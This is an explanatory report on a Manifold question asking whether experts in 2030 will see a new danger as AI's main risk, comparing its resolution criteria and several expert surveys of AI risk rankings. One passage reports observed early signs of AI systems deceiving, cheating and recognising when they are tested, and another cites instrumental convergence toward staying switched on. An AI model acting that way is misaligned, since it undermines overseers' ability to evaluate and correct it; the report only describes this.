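# Forecasting which AI risk experts will rank first, and judging whether that risk is new

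## The question and why it is hard to settle

Manifold's *Is the nature of AI risk completely misunderstood today* is a betting question about how experts will see the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030. Manifold is a website where users post questions about future events and bet play money on the answers. The user who posted this one, mariopasquato, listed four risks that people were already debating: existential risk from misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its makers never intended, with human extinction as the extreme case), technological unemployment, a lack of security in critical applications, and problems of fairness, equity and inclusion. He added "among others", then asked whether people in 2030 would generally regard "something completely different and very important" as the main risk of AI. The answer is due on 31 December 2030 and will be based on "the consensus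 of researchers".

In a copy of the question saved on 13 September 2025, the market price implied a 30% chance of a yes. The copy shows no opening date, but one trader's comment contains the phrase "as of 2023", so the question probably opened between Manifold's founding and the end of that year. The exact date matters because the author has since said that "today" means the day the market opened, and ChatGPT came out partway through that period.

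### Prediction markets and resolution criteria

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. Adams (2026), in *It's Not On The House*, describes the common form, in which traders buy from and sell to one another, and a contract pays a fixed sum, often one dollar, if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If such a contract trades at 30 cents, buyers and sellers are treating the event as about 30% likely. On Manifold, a winning share pays one unit of mana, the site's play money. Someone who believes the true chance is 50% can buy yes shares at 0.30 mana and expect to gain an average of 0.20 mana on each. Buying pushes the price up until nobody thinks the shares are worth buying.

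It is less clear how much weight the price deserves on a question that runs to 2030. Manifold maintains that play money is enough because traders compete for standing. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong (a forum with a long-running debate about AI risk), calls the prices of distant AI questions uninformative and compares them to opinion polls. One reason it gives is that nobody can collect on a bet that humanity dies out, which hardly applies to a question about researchers' opinions. The other is that mana locked up for years could earn more elsewhere. This does apply, since a share bought in September 2025 pays nothing until the end of 2030 unless its owner sells it first.

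Nobody can score a forecast without a resolution criterion, the written rule for deciding which side was right. *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of the real-money platform Polymarket, describes it as a text that fixes what counts as the event and, often, which sources settle it. A standard scoring method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the answer is yes and 0.09 if it is no. If two honest judges would read the same facts differently, the forecaster's score depends on which of them is judging.

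Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, point out that forecasting research is effectively limited to events defined clearly enough for people to determine whether they occurred, and that most real-world forecasts are not that clear. Some forecasters benefit from this vagueness. A speaker at Edge (2015), in a class on superforecasting (the study of unusually accurate forecasters), described pundits who present a dramatic scenario without specifying any conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can ever show that they were wrong.

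Vague criteria also affect a market's price. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) discusses a contract about Iran that traders had priced close to zero because they agreed that a rescue operation did not meet the criterion. The contract then resolved against them. They had misjudged how someone would read the rule, rather than the events themselves. The 30% on Manifold is ambiguous in a similar way, because traders with different beliefs can arrive at the same figure. One trader may think that a new leading risk has a 30% chance and trust the author to recognise it. Another may put that chance at 50%, expect the author to accept the risk as "completely different" only half the time, and allow a 10% chance that he rules yes even if no such risk appears. This also gives 30% (0.25 plus 0.05).

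Platforms with rulebooks and lawyers run into the same difficulty. In February 2026, traders bet about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform" at the Super Bowl. Adams recounts that she danced and mouthed lyrics in the background of the halftime show, without a microphone. Polymarket ruled that this was a performance. Kalshi, whose rulebook excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, found the case ambiguous and paid out at the last traded price, 26 cents for yes and 74 for no.

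A closer parallel is an April 2026 Kalshi question about the "top AI model" of the month. According to *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), the rule referred to the "top-ranked" model without naming a leaderboard, although several plausible ones exist, and the researchers dropped the question from their experiment. "The main risk of AI" has the same defect because it doesn't specify which ranking to use.

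*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often traders dispute outcomes when a contract has no identifiable source. Among some 529,000 Polymarket contracts with observable dispute histories, traders formally challenged the outcome of 0.31%. The share was 0.08% for contracts settled by an automatic price feed and 1.01% for those with no identifiable source. These are associations, and even the higher figure is low. But Polymarket's contracts mostly concern things like the price of a cryptocurrency over fifteen minutes or the total score of a match, where the answer is usually plain even if the rule is badly drafted. The consensus of researchers has no named source and may have no plain answer.

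### What the author has added since

The person who writes a question on Manifold also settles it. Manifold lets creators use their judgment and steps in only in exceptional circumstances. Creators can cancel a market, which returns the traders' mana, and controversial resolution criteria are an accepted reason to cancel. The best guide to how the question about 2030 will be settled is therefore what its creator, mariopasquato, has told traders in the comments. By contrast, Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* reports that Kalshi resolves ambiguities itself. Polymarket hands disputes to the holders of a cryptocurrency token, and the Wall Street Journal could link at least 60% of the active voters among them to Polymarket betting accounts.

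A trader called StevenK asked the author what a risk had to be completely different from. If people in 2030 think the most important thing is something that had been the subject of three LessWrong posts by 2023, does that count? The author replied that in hindsight it is easy to find a relatively obscure earlier version of almost any idea. He proposed counting papers on arXiv, the site where researchers post preprints. A topic would be too familiar to count if it already had at least half as many papers there as the least popular of his examples, so three forum posts would not disqualify a risk.

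Another trader, Shalun, asked about the use of AI in molecular biology and chemistry. The author first took this to mean biological nanobots, but Shalun meant something simpler, the creation of deadly new viruses or prions. The author replied that he would classify that as "lack of security in critical applications", and that people had already discussed AI-enabled bioterrorism.

This reply reads "lack of security in critical applications" broadly. Most readers would take the phrase to mean something like attackers breaking into the AI that runs a hospital or a power grid, but someone who uses AI to design a virus need not break into anything. If the category is that broad, it would also cover many dangers that nobody has yet thought of, so a yes becomes less likely. The author also gave two reasons, that the risk belongs to a category on his list and that people had talked about it before.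 Neither is the same as the preprint test. A danger could have almost no papers about it in 2023 and still fall within one of the four categories, and he has not said which test would then decide the answer.

Traders on the big platforms dread clarifications issued after betting has begun. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* describes a student who lost $35,000 in June 2026. He had bet that the company Strategy would sell bitcoin by 31 May. It did, but it disclosed the sale on 1 June, and Polymarket then explained that the news had come too late to count. Critics call this changing the rules of a bet with money already at stake. Experienced traders replied that Polymarket had followed its own precedents. Such clarifications are uncommon. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,549 by question creators among about 185,000 Polymarket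 questions.

By comparison, mariopasquato behaved well. When he realised that he had never defined "today", he said so and offered to refund anyone who was unhappy with the definition. But of these clarifications, only the bioterrorism ruling appears in the market's description, in a note dated 25 December 2024 that an AI system wrote from his comment. The preprint threshold and the meaning of "today" are still only in the comments, so a trader who reads only the description will miss them.

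### What a judge would have to decide

The answer can change a great deal depending on who counts as a researcher. The word could cover everyone who publishes on machine learning, only people who work on AI safety, or also the economists and lawyers who study what AI does to society. Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI* avoids part of the problem by relying on the most recent survey at a major machine-learning conference, and its author cites a 2022 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of human extinction at about 5%. A commenter on the same Manifold question reported an informal poll of 58 people in an AI safety channel at one such conference in 2023, which gave an average of 32%. The commenter thought this too high, partly because these were safety people who had chosen to respond, and partly because the poll counted everyone who ticked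 "0 to 20%", about half the group, as saying 10%. Counting all of them as zero would still leave an average of 27%. An average isn't directly comparable to a median, and 58 volunteers aren't a representative sample, but a judge who asked only such people in 2030 could easily reach a different conclusion about which risk ranks first.

The author also never set a threshold for consensus. Suppose that in 2030, 35% of researchers name some new danger as the main one, 25% name misalignment, and the rest divide equally between unemployment and fairness. The new danger would be the most common answer, but nearly two thirds of researchers would have put something else first. Nor did the author say how the market should resolve if there is no consensus. Resolving it to no seems natural, since nothing new would then be "generally considered" the main risk, but cancelling it would also be defensible.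 It is unclear, too, whose opinion "generally considered" refers to. The sentence containing that phrase does not mention researchers, although the rule that follows it does, and the public could be preoccupied with a different danger from the one that worries specialists.

"Main risk" could mean the likeliest harm, the worst harm or the one that most needs work now. A researcher might think large-scale unemployment nearly certain and extinction improbable, and still call extinction the main risk because so much more is at stake. Two people with identical beliefs about the future can therefore give different answers. A workable substitute is the leading risk, the one that a majority or plurality of a defined group ranks first, though someone still has to tell the group what "first" means. The risk must also be "very important", so if researchers came to think that AI posed only minor dangers,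 the answer would be no even if their top-ranked risk were new.

Judging whether a risk is "completely different" requires a list of risks that were already known on a given date. The date is the market's opening, but the list is harder to settle. Read strictly, it contains only the four risks the author named, which leaves out many familiar ones. Manifold's *Which types of AI risks will see a growth in global attention* lists disinformation, privacy erosion and warfare as options. None of these is among the four, yet it would be strange to call any of them new if it ranked first in 2030. The words "among others" and the preprint threshold both suggest that the author meant a longer list, but he has never written it down. He also hasn't said how different a risk must be to qualify, for instance whether a new route to an old catastrophe would count.

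Manifold allows questions this loose. *Will people regularly trust AI systems to "know best"* will be decided by its creator "mostly on 'vibes'", and traders bet on it knowing that. A promise to follow the consensus of researchers sounds more objective, but for now it leaves nearly as much to the judge.

### The title and the text

The title is about a misunderstanding, while the text beneath it is about a change of priorities, and either can happen without the other. By 2030, engineers might have largely solved misalignment, and researchers might worry most about a danger from a technology nobody had built in 2023. The answer based on the text would then be yes, even though the researchers of 2023 may have ranked the dangers of their day correctly and success with one simply moved another to the top. Alternatively, researchers in 2030 might still put misalignment first, but have found that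 it comes about in a way that earlier writers got entirely wrong. In that case, the answer would be yes based on the title and no based on the text.

Researchers' views in 2030 are enough to settle the question as written, but they don't establish whether the earlier view was a misunderstanding. Researchers might move to a new leading risk because of fashion or funding, and the older view might have been better.

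A question that matched the title would have to ask later experts to judge earlier ones. Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe* does this by asking what level of risk people should have assessed in 2023. One commenter there expects enormous hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was foreseeable all along. Experts who have lived safely to 2100 may find the fears of 2023 overblown even if those fears were reasonable at the time. The text of the 2030 question at least avoids this problem, since it doesn't require experts to judge the past.

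A forecaster should give the market's text priority over its title. Nechepurenko writes of Polymarket that "a title is not the governing rule", and the only rule here is the sentence about the consensus of researchers. But the person who wrote the title will also settle the market, and if he can't find an answer in the text, he may well go back to what he originally wanted to know.

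## Which AI risks experts rank highest now

Judging in 2030 whether experts have settled on a new main risk requires knowing which risk they ranked first before then. Several research groups have tried to find out, and their rankings differ, partly because they asked different people different questions. The most detailed recent attempt is a Delphi study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, and between rounds they see one another's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway everyone else, and experts who read each other's reasons may find that they disagreed only about the meaning of a word. A Delphi study need not end in agreement, and the experts in this one still disagreed about which risks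 matter most.

### The MIT Delphi study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. About 79% completed all three rounds. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some were invited, some came through colleagues and others put themselves forward. Nearly half worked at universities, and only nine worked at frontier AI companies. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel also included risk managers from large companies, government policymakers and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes. Most of them study or manage the harms of AI for a living. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer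 for such a survey may also be more worried than their peers.

The experts worked from a fixed list of 24 risks, taken from an MIT project that had collected 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and sorted most of them into categories. Three are about people misusing AI (weapons and cyberattacks, large-scale disinformation, fraud), and two are about how people relate to it (overreliance, loss of human agency). Two are about misinformation (falsehoods that AI spreads by accident, the loss of a shared reality), two about privacy and security, and three about discrimination, toxic content and systems that work worse for some groups. The six social and environmental risks are power centralization, inequality and unemployment, the devaluation of human effort, competitive dynamics, governance failure and environmental harm. The last six are about the systems themselves: misalignment, dangerous capabilities,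 unreliability, lack of transparency, interactions among many AI agents, and the welfare of AI systems.

Experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They had to assume that governments and organisations would carry on as they were and take no further precautions against AI. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told them to use the highest level that applied if a risk could do several kinds of harm.

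Suppose an expert gives 10 points to minor harm (level 2), 40 to substantial (3), 30 to severe (4) and 20 to catastrophic (5). The expected severity is then 0.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 + 1.0, or 3.6. These are the five risks with the highest averages:

| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophic harm, 2025–2030 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
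| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that are good at things like deception, hacking, weapons design or copying themselves, whether the harm comes from a malicious user, a misaligned system or an accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" applies only when a person uses AI as a weapon. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could fit either category. "Competitive dynamics" is the race between companies or states that tempts them to release unsafe systems, so it is more a cause of other harms than a harm in itself.

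The order within this table means very little, because three risks tie for first place and only 0.05 points separate them from the fifth. The order also changes if the risks are ranked only by their chance of catastrophe. Misalignment isn't in the top five by mean severity, but it had about a 17% chance of catastrophic harm, well above false information. The experts' comments suggest that its average was lower because they were split, which would put many points at both ends of the scale. Some thought that current AI systems have no goals of their own that could conflict with ours, while others thought such a conflict was unlikely but could be disastrous within a short time.

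The scale's top level, 5, includes both human extinction and a financial loss of $100 billion. A researcher who puts misalignment first because it could kill everyone can express that only by giving more points to a level that also includes much smaller disasters.

Saeri and colleagues then asked the experts to assume that governments and organisations would take "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions. The experts rated all 24 risks as less severe under this assumption. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 7% for competitive dynamics and 9% for misalignment. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm at 12%, and power centralization and inequality and unemployment at 11%. Environmental harm isn't in the top five if people take no further precautions. Anyone who names a main risk is therefore assuming something about what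 people will do to prevent it, usually without saying so.

### Why severity and concern give different orders

The study also included a simpler question that comes closer to what a judge would need in 2030. Experts of every speciality saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Power centralization followed with 23.5%, then disinformation and influence with 22.1%, and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities with 21.6% each. If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%, so the top risk's share was only about twice what chance would produce. The experts didn't rank their choices, so the share who would have put weapons and cyberattacks first is at most 26.8%, and probably much lower.

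Some risks ranked very differently on the two lists. Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on AI and unwise trust in it, was eighth among the experts' concerns but only twentieth by severity. One reason is that the severity score came only from the 111 or so experts who claimed to know about overreliance, while the whole panel could choose it as a concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may find risks outside their own field more salient.

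The severity scale is probably the more important reason. It covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses, damage to infrastructure, and violations of privacy or civil rights, but not loneliness or millions of people slowly losing the habit of thinking for themselves. An expert could believe that overreliance will affect nearly everyone and still have no basis on the scale for rating it catastrophic by 2030. The same expert could name it as a top concern, because that doesn't require measuring the harm on the scale.

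The two questions also differ in how many risks an expert can mark as serious. Experts rating risks one at a time can give high scores to as many as they like, but with only three choices, they may have to choose between similar risks. False information ranked fifth by severity but missed the top five concerns, which included both disinformation and loss of consensus reality. An expert worried about AI's effect on public knowledge could have chosen any of these, and merging them might have changed which risk came first.

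The ratings for AI welfare show how such a survey could miss an unfamiliar risk. The experts were supposed to rate harm to AI systems on a scale designed for harm to people and institutions, and many found this confusing. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main charts and warned against reading the low scores as a judgment that the issue is unimportant. If the leading risk of 2030 is a kind of harm that nobody has built a scale for, a survey like this one may underrate it for some time.

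### What forecasters expect to go wrong

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the probabilities of specific events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. One question was about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031.

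The forecasters most often expected the cause to be either a cyberattack or an error that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Military systems that use AI ranked next, followed by a lower tier of transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The institute's summary ranks the causes but doesn't give a percentage for each, so it isn't clear how far ahead the leading causes were.

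Much of the difference between this ranking and the Delphi ranking comes from the definitions. An accident that kills 50 people would count in LEAP but would reach only level 3 (1 to 99 casualties) on the Delphi scale. LEAP's lower threshold therefore brings in crashes and power grid failures, which rarely kill a million people. LEAP also has separate categories for cyberattacks, military systems and deliberate weaponisation, which would mostly fall under a single Delphi heading, "weapons and cyberattacks". That heading might well have come first in LEAP if the institute had used it.

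Power centralization is missing from LEAP's list of causes because it happens gradually, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden event with a death toll. A separate LEAP question covers it better. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight large democracies among the world's ten biggest economies will become authoritarian by 2040.

The probabilities are harder to reconcile. Multiplying the median expert's 62% by the 25% for 2031 gives roughly a 16% chance of a major harm event by then. Yet the Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though a catastrophe has to meet a higher standard in most respects. The Delphi figure is higher partly because its scale also counts intangible harms, such as a worldwide collapse of trust, and partly because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a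 few very worried people can pull upwards, while LEAP reports medians. The Delphi panel was probably also more pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues caution that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do, so the panel's ranking is more useful than its percentages.

Experts in LEAP also forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert gave it a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Experts who agree on the dangers of each kind of AI could still rank the risks differently if they expect different kinds of AI.

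### Other experts, other lists

A survey described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked AI researchers in general to name their greatest worry in their own words, which neither of the previous two studies did. Malicious use came first with 11%, followed by misuse with 10%, misinformation with 9% and jobs with 7%. Only 3% named existential risk, which wasn't among the ten most common answers. An open question is useful for spotting new risks because people can name ones that nobody has thought to list. But someone then has to sort the answers, and malicious use and misuse must have been hard to tell apart.

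People who work on AI safety often give a different answer. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a researcher interviewed 17 of them. Many still held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, though more disagreed than the researcher had expected. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish a percentage, but the contrast with the 3% among researchers in general is very large.

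National security specialists are the only group in which most people chose the same answer. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of American professionals conducted between April and July 2026, 72% put "adversarial misuse" among the top three threats, and automated disinformation came second. But adversarial misuse is a very broad category that includes both biological and cyber weapons, and the question was about threats to the United States. On another question in the same survey, a different risk ranked first, the lack of international norms for military AI. According to the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, more than a third of respondents were extremely concerned about it, and nobody gave that rating to any other risk in the question.

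The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence and does not poll experts, so it lists risks without ranking them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The risks in AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, unreliable AI agents and loss of control. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. It remains uncertain whether AI helps cyberattackers or defenders more. AI agents are a particular worry because people have less opportunity to step in before a mistake does harm.

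Bengio said in an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) that several concerns had been purely theoretical until the past year. Researchers have since seen early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is an AI system's ability to recognise, for example, that someone is testing it. All of these were already established reasons to worry about misalignment. Stronger evidence could move misalignment back up the rankings by 2030, but that would not make it a new risk.

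### The ranking in 2023

The best record of opinion near the time the Manifold question opened comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The survey asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information, such as deepfakes, came first, with 86% saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The manipulation of public opinion came second, with 79%. Dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people each received 73%, and worsening economic inequality received 71%.

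Bias came next in the published chart, followed by a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals. The last four were people spending less time with one another, automation leaving most people economically powerless, misaligned systems reducing the role of humans in decisions, and people struggling to find meaning without work. More than 30% of respondents were worried about even the lowest-ranked of the eleven risks.

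Researchers rated each scenario separately, and at least five scenarios received large majorities, so the 86% figure for false information does not show how many considered it the main risk of AI. Grace and colleagues also point out that "concern" could mean that a scenario is especially likely, especially bad or both. This matters because a catastrophe from wrongly set goals ranked only seventh in the chart, yet in answer to another question the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

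Respondents could also add their own scenario under "other". Only 115 did so, and 75% of them thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Few researchers in 2023 felt strongly enough about an unlisted danger to write it down, although people often skip such options in surveys.

This survey is more likely than most to represent AI researchers. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, says her team wrote to about 20,000 of them, didn't mention risk in the invitation, and received answers from 15%. She contrasts this with the 4% response rate of the survey that Responsible AI UK describes. Grace is defending her own work, but a lower response rate does make an unrepresentative sample more likely.

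Repeating the eleven-scenario question would be the most direct way to find out whether opinion has changed. Grace's team ran another round in 2024, and she wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon". They still appear to be unpublished, and the AI Impacts blog lists no post later than hers. Until they come out, comparing 2023 with the present requires surveys that differ in date and in almost every other way.

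### Real changes and apparent ones

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | What came highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors of AI research, October 2023 | Concern that each of eleven scenarios deserves over thirty years | False information (86%), opinion manipulation (79%) |
| Responsible AI UK | AI researchers | Their greatest worry, in their own words | Malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) |
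| Saeri and colleagues, severity | Specialists in each risk, late 2025 | Level of harm over five years | Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks (tied) |
| Saeri and colleagues, concern | The whole expert panel, late 2025 | Up to three greatest concerns over five years | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts and superforecasters, May–June 2026 | Likely causes of a major harm event by 2050 | Infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, then military systems |
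| Institute for Security and Technology | US national security professionals, April–July 2026 | Top three threats to US national security | Adversarial misuse (72%), then automated disinformation |

The rise of weapons and cyberattacks above false information is the difference in this table most likely to reflect a real change of opinion. In 2023, researchers were more likely to be seriously concerned about false information than about dangerous groups with powerful tools. Two years later, the Delphi experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks first, and false information wasn't in their top five. A plausible reason for the change is that AI systems became much better at coding between the two surveys. Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the Delphi study, told MIT Sloan that weapons and cyberattacks ranked high because AI is so well suited to coding.

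But the respondents, the time horizon and the wording also changed. The 2023 scenario was about dangerous groups, while the Delphi category also covers states that build autonomous weapons. The Delphi list included several risks involving false or manipulative information, which may have split the vote. A shift in opinion probably explains some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these surveys.

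Other differences come from which risks each survey listed. Competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities weren't among the eleven scenarios in 2023, so their high positions in 2025 don't show that anyone became more worried about them. Existential risk ranks low among AI researchers but is prominent among safety specialists, a difference that comes mainly from who answered.

No narrowly defined risk has majority support as the main AI risk in any of these surveys. The 86% for false information comes from a question that let respondents express concern about any number of risks, and the 72% for adversarial misuse is for a broad category that respondents only had to place in their top three. If a forecaster has to name one leading risk for 2025 and 2026, the best choice is deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, because some version of it is at or near the top of every recent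 ranking. The Manifold question's creator would probably not count it as new, because he has already placed AI-enabled bioterrorism under "lack of security in critical applications". Power centralization isn't one of his four examples, but researchers were already rating authoritarian control and inequality in 2023.

Expert opinion is so divided that a new risk could rank first in a survey like the Delphi study with support from little more than a quarter of the panel. To win a majority, it would need more agreement than any risk on today's lists has received.

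## Choosing the experts and measuring their agreement

Whether a new risk ranks first in 2030 will depend partly on who counts as an expert, what the experts are asked and how much agreement counts as a consensus. Each of these choices can change the result even if no expert changes their mind.

### Which experts to ask

One option is to ask everyone who writes about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) give the full results of the survey that Responsible AI UK described. They emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on arXiv since 2020. These included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study its use, though three quarters of respondents said their jobs mostly involved AI.

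AI Impacts surveyed authors from a narrower set of venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. People who publish there often study bias and accountability, so leaving them out probably lowers the ranking of risks in those areas.

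Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared safety specialists with other AI experts. He surveyed 111 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) They rated statements from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI that does science better than the best human scientists. These are the average ratings for four of the nine statements:

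| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

These are big gaps for a five-point scale, but the safety group was tiny. It made up 9.3% of respondents, so it had about ten members at most, and its averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests it had seven. Most members came from the Cambridge fellowship that also paid for the survey.

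Field argues that the experts disagree because many of them don't know the safety literature. He asked how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Some 63% had at most heard of it, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. (His abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.) The people least familiar with such concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe.

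However, the relationship is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. It also isn't clear which causes which, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field had his respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and then rate the statements again, but their views barely changed. This is slight evidence against the theory that sceptics just haven't encountered the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of it.

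Experts chosen for their knowledge of a particular danger are therefore likely to worry about it. If a new risk emerges by 2030, it will have its own specialists, and a judge who treats them as the relevant experts will almost guarantee that it ranks first.

An invited panel lets the organisers balance different fields, but it gives whoever draws up the list great influence. Shang notes in *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* that researchers still disagree about what makes someone an expert and how many experts a panel needs. A list of the most cited AI researchers would be harder to rig, but researchers earn those citations for technical work, often from years ago, and can collect thousands without having thought much about harm. Eminent people are also hard to recruit. Mitchell ignored an invitation to the AI Impacts survey, as she generally does when strangers email her requests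 that would add to her work.

Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, argue for surveying a broad range of scientists. They say that the idea of a "true expert" has been used to shut important voices out of scientific debates, and that a small group of specialists can become an echo chamber. When they asked scientists in several fields whether a virus causes COVID-19, 93.5% of physicists agreed, almost the same share as among all respondents. But physicists can accept what virologists have established, and no comparable body of settled findings exists on which danger of AI is greatest. The contrast between safety researchers and their colleagues suggests that the choice of group matters far more for that question.

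Experts' views may also depend on their country. Vickers and colleagues recall that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift as hopeless, while those in South Africa were more open to it. Only 8% of the arXiv authors who gave a country worked in China, and the survey was available only in English. About 79% of the MIT panel came from Europe or North America.

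A question about "researchers" in general most naturally refers to a broad population, such as authors at a named set of AI conferences that includes ethics conferences. Publishing safety specialists' results separately would show whether the answer depends on them.

### Who answers

Most people who receive these surveys never reply. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, while Grace gives 4% for the same survey. Both figures are right, because about 7,600 people (7.6% of those invited) started the questionnaire, but the analysis covers only 4,260 (4.3%). In the MIT study, 20% of the 826 people whom the team invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. Nobody can calculate a response rate for those who volunteered.

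A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply think differently from the people who don't. Suppose that 15% of researchers respond to a survey in 2030, and 40% of them name a new danger as the main risk. The true share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other researchers agree, to 91%, if all of them do. Neither extreme is plausible, but ordinary differences between the two groups can still change the result. For example, if 35% of all researchers put the new danger first, and they are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, they will make up 52% of the respondents, and a minority view will look like the majority view.

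People with a new worry might well be more eager to answer an expert survey. Mitchell suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who want to be heard. Field thinks that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his. Neither could check, because nobody knows what the people who didn't reply think.

Late replies may indicate how non-respondents would have answered. Vickers and colleagues sent one reminder, two weeks after their first email. By then, 95.2% of respondents had agreed that a virus causes COVID-19, but the final figure was 93.2%, which implies that only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. People who never replied may have been even less likely to agree. A judge in 2030 could make the same comparison. If support for the new risk were much lower among late respondents, its true share would probably be lower than the survey suggested.

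### What to ask them

The arXiv survey shows how much the form of a question matters, because the same people answered two versions of it. When they could tick any number of harms from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew (2025). When they had to write down the one thing that worried them most, 4.0% gave an answer about privacy and 8.8% gave one about misinformation, which was no longer the most common concern.

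The obvious way to find out which risk people consider the main one is to ask them to name one. The MIT team let them pick three, which records their concerns more fully but loses the order. The team didn't ask for a full ranking because putting 24 risks in order is hard, the bottom of such a list is mostly noise, and people who tested the survey found it artificial to rank more than a few. It could still have asked which of the three came first.

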